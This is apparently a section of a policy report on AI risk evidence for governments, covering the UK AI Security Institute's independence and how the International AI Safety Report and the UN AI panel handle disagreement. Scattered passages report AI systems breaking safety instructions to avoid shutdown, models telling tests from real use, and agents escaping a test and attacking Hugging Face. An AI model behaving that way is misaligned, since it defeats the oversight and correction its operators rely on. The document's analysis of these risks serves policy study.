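Even a test designed to settle a dispute about the long term may barely affect it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, learning whether an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would have narrowed the gap between sceptical and concerned participants only slightly.

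Testing has better evidence behind it than advisory offices or fellowships do, because it produces new measurements. No study seems to have examined whether ministers make better decisions after reading them.

### Access, staff and independence

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so a company that disliked one set of results could refuse the next test. In April 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There is no public sign that the institute has softened a finding to keep its access, but officials should still ask whether the developer saw a report before publication and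 what changes it requested.

OTA had almost the opposite powers. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but the law that created the office barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Congress never repealed that law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. A reopened OTA could presumably demand an AI lab's test records, and it could pay another organisation to run new tests.

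Testers and labs also draw on the same small group of people. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its research director. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. People with that background know where a company's own tests are likely to be weak, but they may share some of their former colleagues' assumptions. An official could ask whether the institute has a rule like METR's for staff who receive job offers from the labs they are assessing.

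A government institute differs from METR in more than size. It can work with the intelligence services and compare its results with secret information about real attackers, though it may then be unable to publish its reasons. It also answers to ministers, whereas METR depends on donors. Ministers have their own hopes for AI. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan described the institute's purpose partly as ensuring that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament).

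The two have also produced different kinds of evidence. The institute's simulations showed what a model could do when told to attack. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, which no test of a single model could reveal. If both reached the same conclusion from separate tests, their agreement would be stronger evidence because taxpayers fund the institute and donors fund METR. Both could still miss a problem that the company had hidden from them.

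Members of Parliament have a further difficulty, because the institute belongs to the government they are supposed to scrutinise. Members of Congress had a similar complaint in the 1960s, that they depended on the executive's experts. After OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The committee could also ask the institute's researchers to give evidence directly, and have POST or its own adviser read the test results first and suggest questions.

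## Do international scientific panels settle disagreement or hide it?

Most governments have no testing institute like Britain's and no parliamentary technology office like Germany's, so they depend on outside reviews of AI risk. Two international bodies now write such reviews for all governments. When scientists from rival countries agree, officials have good reason to believe them. But a panel can also reach agreement by choosing words so vague that nobody objects, and readers can't always tell whether the scientists really agree.

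### How the two bodies write their reports

The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report* and says it will provide the secretariat until the countries involved agree on a permanent home (UK government, 2025). Under the rules for the first report, Bengio had the final decision on its scope, writers and wording (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate an adviser to comment on drafts, but no adviser could veto a sentence. Advisers who still disagreed with the near-final text could ask for a footnote or an appendix.

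The rules required the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves fast, the rules also allowed sources that had not passed peer review, as long as they were good.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, including Stephen Casper, who argues that governments shouldn't wait for strong evidence before requiring disclosure, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. With both involved, the text has probably survived more criticism than one from a single school of thought. But neither has to agree with all of it, and Bengio alone is ultimately responsible for it.

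Reports that the United States declined to back this edition are hard to confirm from the document itself. The US could have nominated an adviser because it attended the Bletchley summit, but Bengio and colleagues name China and not the US among the nominating countries. Their list is probably complete, since its 32 entries fit their description of "over 30 countries and international organisations". The omission is consistent with a refusal but doesn't prove one.

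The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Arab News reported in *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* that the Secretary-General proposed 40 members and the assembly confirmed them. They come from 37 countries, serve for three years in a personal capacity, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Its first full report is due in 2027.

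In that preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and adds that it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. It doesn't specify how many members must agree for a consensus to count as broad.

People often compare the UN's AI panel with its climate panel, the IPCC, but governments have much more control over the IPCC's text:

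| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Its scientific leadership, largely from government nominees |
| Who settles the wording | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" | The authors, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
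| What happens to dissent | Advisers can ask for a footnote or appendix | A general disclaimer covers all members | Authors grade how far the experts agree |
| Rules on interests | Reports should be transparent about contributors' interests | Members promise to take no instructions | Authors declare interests confidentially to a committee |

### Loss of control in both reports

The two bodies have handled disagreement about loss of control differently. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* said that expert opinion varied "greatly", according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. An official who reads this learns the main positions, but not how many experts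 hold each one.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. They also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This is evidence about one way control could fail, but not an estimate of how likely that is.

The UN panel's July report does not similarly explain who believes what. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more independence, and that reliable methods of keeping control "are lacking". It cites no source for the first claim. In one place, it supports the second with only a 2015 paper co-written by Nate Soares, who has since argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A paper from 2015 cannot show that the problem was still unsolved in 2026.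 The panel had better evidence available, including laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel also gives seven examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. They include jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. An official might infer that the panel is confident about loss of control, or that it simply chose other examples.

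The same panel presents disagreement about economics well. It gives forecasts ranging from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explains that they rest on different assumptions. It also contrasts American data, in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse, with Danish data showing almost no effect. Economists had published numbers that the panel could compare. Forecasters have also published numbers on AI catastrophe, such as those from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but the panel didn't use them.

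Its next publication, a September 2026 brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was more careful. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief separates what happened in the attack from what might happen later. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

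The brief also defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition could cover both an agent that its operators fail to stop for a weekend and one that nobody can ever stop. An expert who thinks the first is nearly certain and the second nearly impossible could agree with a colleague that "loss of control" is a real danger, while disagreeing about whether humanity is at risk.

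### What a consensus leaves out

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told reporters in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* that the July report was "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. Her remarks don't quite fit the disclaimer, because if all 40 members agreed on everything in the report, none would need to be excused from endorsing it.

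The report is a minimum estimate of its members' concern only if they removed claims solely for being too alarming. Suppose one draft sentence says that current methods will fail to control more capable AI, and another that current AI is far too weak to threaten humanity. If a few members object to each, both sentences are cut. The report then understates some members' fears and others' doubts, so a reader shouldn't assume that the experts are privately more worried than they sound.

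A consensus can also hide a wide split. If 20 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20 put it at 30%, all 40 could accept the panel's actual sentence that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Reporting the average, 15.5%, would be no better, since none of them believes it. An official would learn far more from a sentence giving both figures and the main reason for the difference.

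A week after the panel reported, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had presented a consensus that smoothed over the disagreement it has a mandate to document. They don't mention that the economics chapter does document disagreement, but they are right about the report's treatment of loss of control.

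In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a minority whom the others can't dismiss improves that discussion. They recommend that group members accept a position as the group's own even if some personally reject it, as long as the group accurately reports who disagreed. An official who sees a recorded dissent then knows that someone tested the majority's reasoning.

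In *Keep It Complex*, published in *Nature* the same year, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex argued that advisers should give "plural and conditional" advice, which shows how the answer depends on the assumptions. For example, a panel might write that the danger of losing control of AI is high if companies keep training agents as they do now and testing doesn't improve, but much lower if either changes. A minister could then ask which condition applies instead of having to choose between experts.

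The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection shows how seeking agreement can hide uncertainty. The panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists understood it too poorly to agree on a number. The IPCC stated the omission, but a planner who copied only the range would have missed one of the largest uncertainties. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues used this case to argue that the IPCC should give more attention to extreme possibilities on which experts don't agree.

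Recording dissent also has drawbacks. A company or government that dislikes a report can quote the single dissenter and ignore the other 39 members. Members from some countries might not feel free to disagree publicly with their government's position. The panel could reduce both problems by publishing anonymous tallies. Presenting the field as evenly split would be harder if a tally showed that 38 members accepted a finding and two rejected it.

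Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council review the panel's reports. The council could have added dissenting footnotes, and changed the wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. The initiative hoped this would win political support, but it would also have let people outside the scientific panel rewrite its findings. The UN chose not to review or approve the panel's findings, and the July report has no dissenting footnotes.

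### How readers interpret words such as "likely"

Even when experts agree on a probability, readers may misunderstand the words used to describe it. The IPCC tries to prevent this by giving those words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood the IPCC's probability phrases. People read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the official meanings. An earlier experiment by Budescu's group found that Americans' interpretations varied with their politics and views on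 climate change.

These readers were laypeople, and some officials have more practice with such language. But the UN panel on AI has no published scale, so its readers get even less help. "May lead to catastrophic outcomes" could mean 1% or 60%. The House of Lords committee's "remote chance" was similarly unclear.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that nobody can justify a percentage for extinction from AI. The IPCC's practice partly answers this objection. When IPCC authors can't give a probability, they grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. A panel on AI could write "limited evidence, low agreement" beside a claim about human extinction and "robust evidence, high agreement" beside a claim that agents sometimes break instructions. Officials would then know which claim could better support a regulation.

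### What people do with consensus and dissent

A panel that wants governments to act may fear that admitting disagreement will give them an excuse not to. Some evidence supports this fear. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that telling Americans about even modest dissent among scientists reduced their support for an environmental policy.

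*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Bojana Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) found that telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans cause climate change made their estimates of the consensus much more accurate. Among the 10,527 participants, the message only slightly increased people's own belief and worry, and it didn't directly increase their support for public action. An international panel that secured agreement on AI risk might therefore change what people think scientists believe without changing what they want governments to do.

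Expressing uncertainty in numbers seems to reduce trust only a little. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range with a statistic lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

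None of these experiments tested officials or AI risk. The climate message also depended on a 97% consensus, and experts are nowhere near that level of agreement on AI catastrophe. A panel that suggested otherwise would misinform its readers, whatever the effect on policy. The BBC experiment suggests that a panel can be open about uncertainty without losing much credibility, but it concerned present facts, such as economic statistics, and readers may react differently to forecasts of catastrophe.

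### Undisclosed interests and the choice of subjects

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the UN panel's financial disclosures. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it doesn't publish the amounts, the conditions or declarations of members' interests. Its list of members gives each person's country but not their employer, so readers can't tell from it who works for an AI company. Bengio and colleagues do print affiliations, but these don't show who pays for each person's research.

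Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to disclose as much about its members' interests as other scientific bodies do. According to them, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They also want a committee that can tell panel members to step aside. They accept that the missing information isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They and their publisher disclosed their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that carried the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

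In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Itemised declarations would have let readers judge such ties for themselves in July.

The panel also relies on companies for some of its evidence, although it warns that confidence in AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Its box on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, cites Anthropic and the browser maker Mozilla but doesn't mention the British AI Security Institute's tests of the same model. The institute had measured how often the model succeeded, and its results would have been a useful check on Anthropic's account.

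The complaint about the panel's choice of subjects is weaker. Tucker and colleagues think the panel prioritised frontier AI and catastrophe over the harms of existing systems, but five of its eight main findings concern unequal access, neglected languages, local conditions, disinformation and human rights. The co-chairs did emphasise loss of control at the launch, so officials who followed the news coverage may have a different impression from those who read the report. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask the panel to explain how it ranks its subjects.

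The *International AI Safety Report* is deliberately narrow. The 2026 edition covers risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's adviser on the first report, told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*) that its purpose was to examine what could go wrong. That is a reasonable division of labour, but officials shouldn't use such a report to decide whether AI does more harm than good.

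Both bodies promise not to recommend policies. Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the UN panel's work. But the panel also writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that a UN platform is a promising place for governments to discuss AI. Such a platform would also suit the UN, which created the panel. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. That advice depends on how one resolves the evidence dilemma, and the panel's findings alone can't resolve it.

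### One chair, two reports

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition of the report. The panel cites that edition at least seven times under two reference numbers, so a reader counting references could mistake it for two sources.

Overlap between two reports limits how far one confirms the other. Suppose the first report raises an official's estimate of the probability of some danger from 10% to 25%. An equally strong and fully independent second report would raise it to 50%. If the overlap cuts the second report's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.2, the estimate rises only to about 29%.

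The true ratio might be higher than 1.2, because the other 37 members of the UN panel could have refused to agree. They include researchers from the United States, China and Russia, who have little obvious reason to protect Bengio's earlier conclusions. Ressa said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". But the panel wrote its report in about six weeks, and many of its members specialise in subjects such as languages, health or children's rights. On loss of control, they may have relied on colleagues who knew the field better, the most prominent of whom is Bengio. A record of which members examined the evidence for each finding would help readers estimate how much their agreement adds.

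Bengio also campaigns for policies under his own name. In October 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In Pielke's terms, he was an issue advocate in that letter, while his work on both reports calls for a science arbiter or an honest broker. He was open about both roles, but the 2024 rules gave him the final say over the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*. Adding a second chair who doubts the danger would be an easy safeguard.

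Duplication is less of a problem than it appears. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* partly to complement the UN panel. The two bodies also offer different kinds of legitimacy. The report draws on advisers from about 30 governments, while the UN panel was appointed by the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. A diplomat from a country that wasn't at Bletchley may accept only the UN panel. The overlap is misleading only if officials treat the two as separate investigations.

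### Have governments used the reports?

Governments have noticed both reports. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a discussion of the 2026 report between Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and the director of the AI Security Institute at the Indian summit in February. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the previous edition to Australian readers.

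Such mentions are weak evidence of influence. Government-nominated advisers are supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on their role. A government may also cite a report because it supports a policy already under way. To show influence, a researcher would need to find a decision that changed after officials read the report, in a way that other pressures don't explain. No public record seems to show this for either body, although the UN panel has had only a few months to have an effect.

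In November 2026, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The panel's work may have encouraged him, but he also cited recent cyberattacks and warnings from AI companies, and he had already urged governments to act in July.

In the other case, an official's public position differed from the panel's. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, the UN panel had warned in its brief that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities and might fail once agents could plan around them. Virkkunen may have read the brief and disagreed, thought the law could adapt, or never seen the brief.
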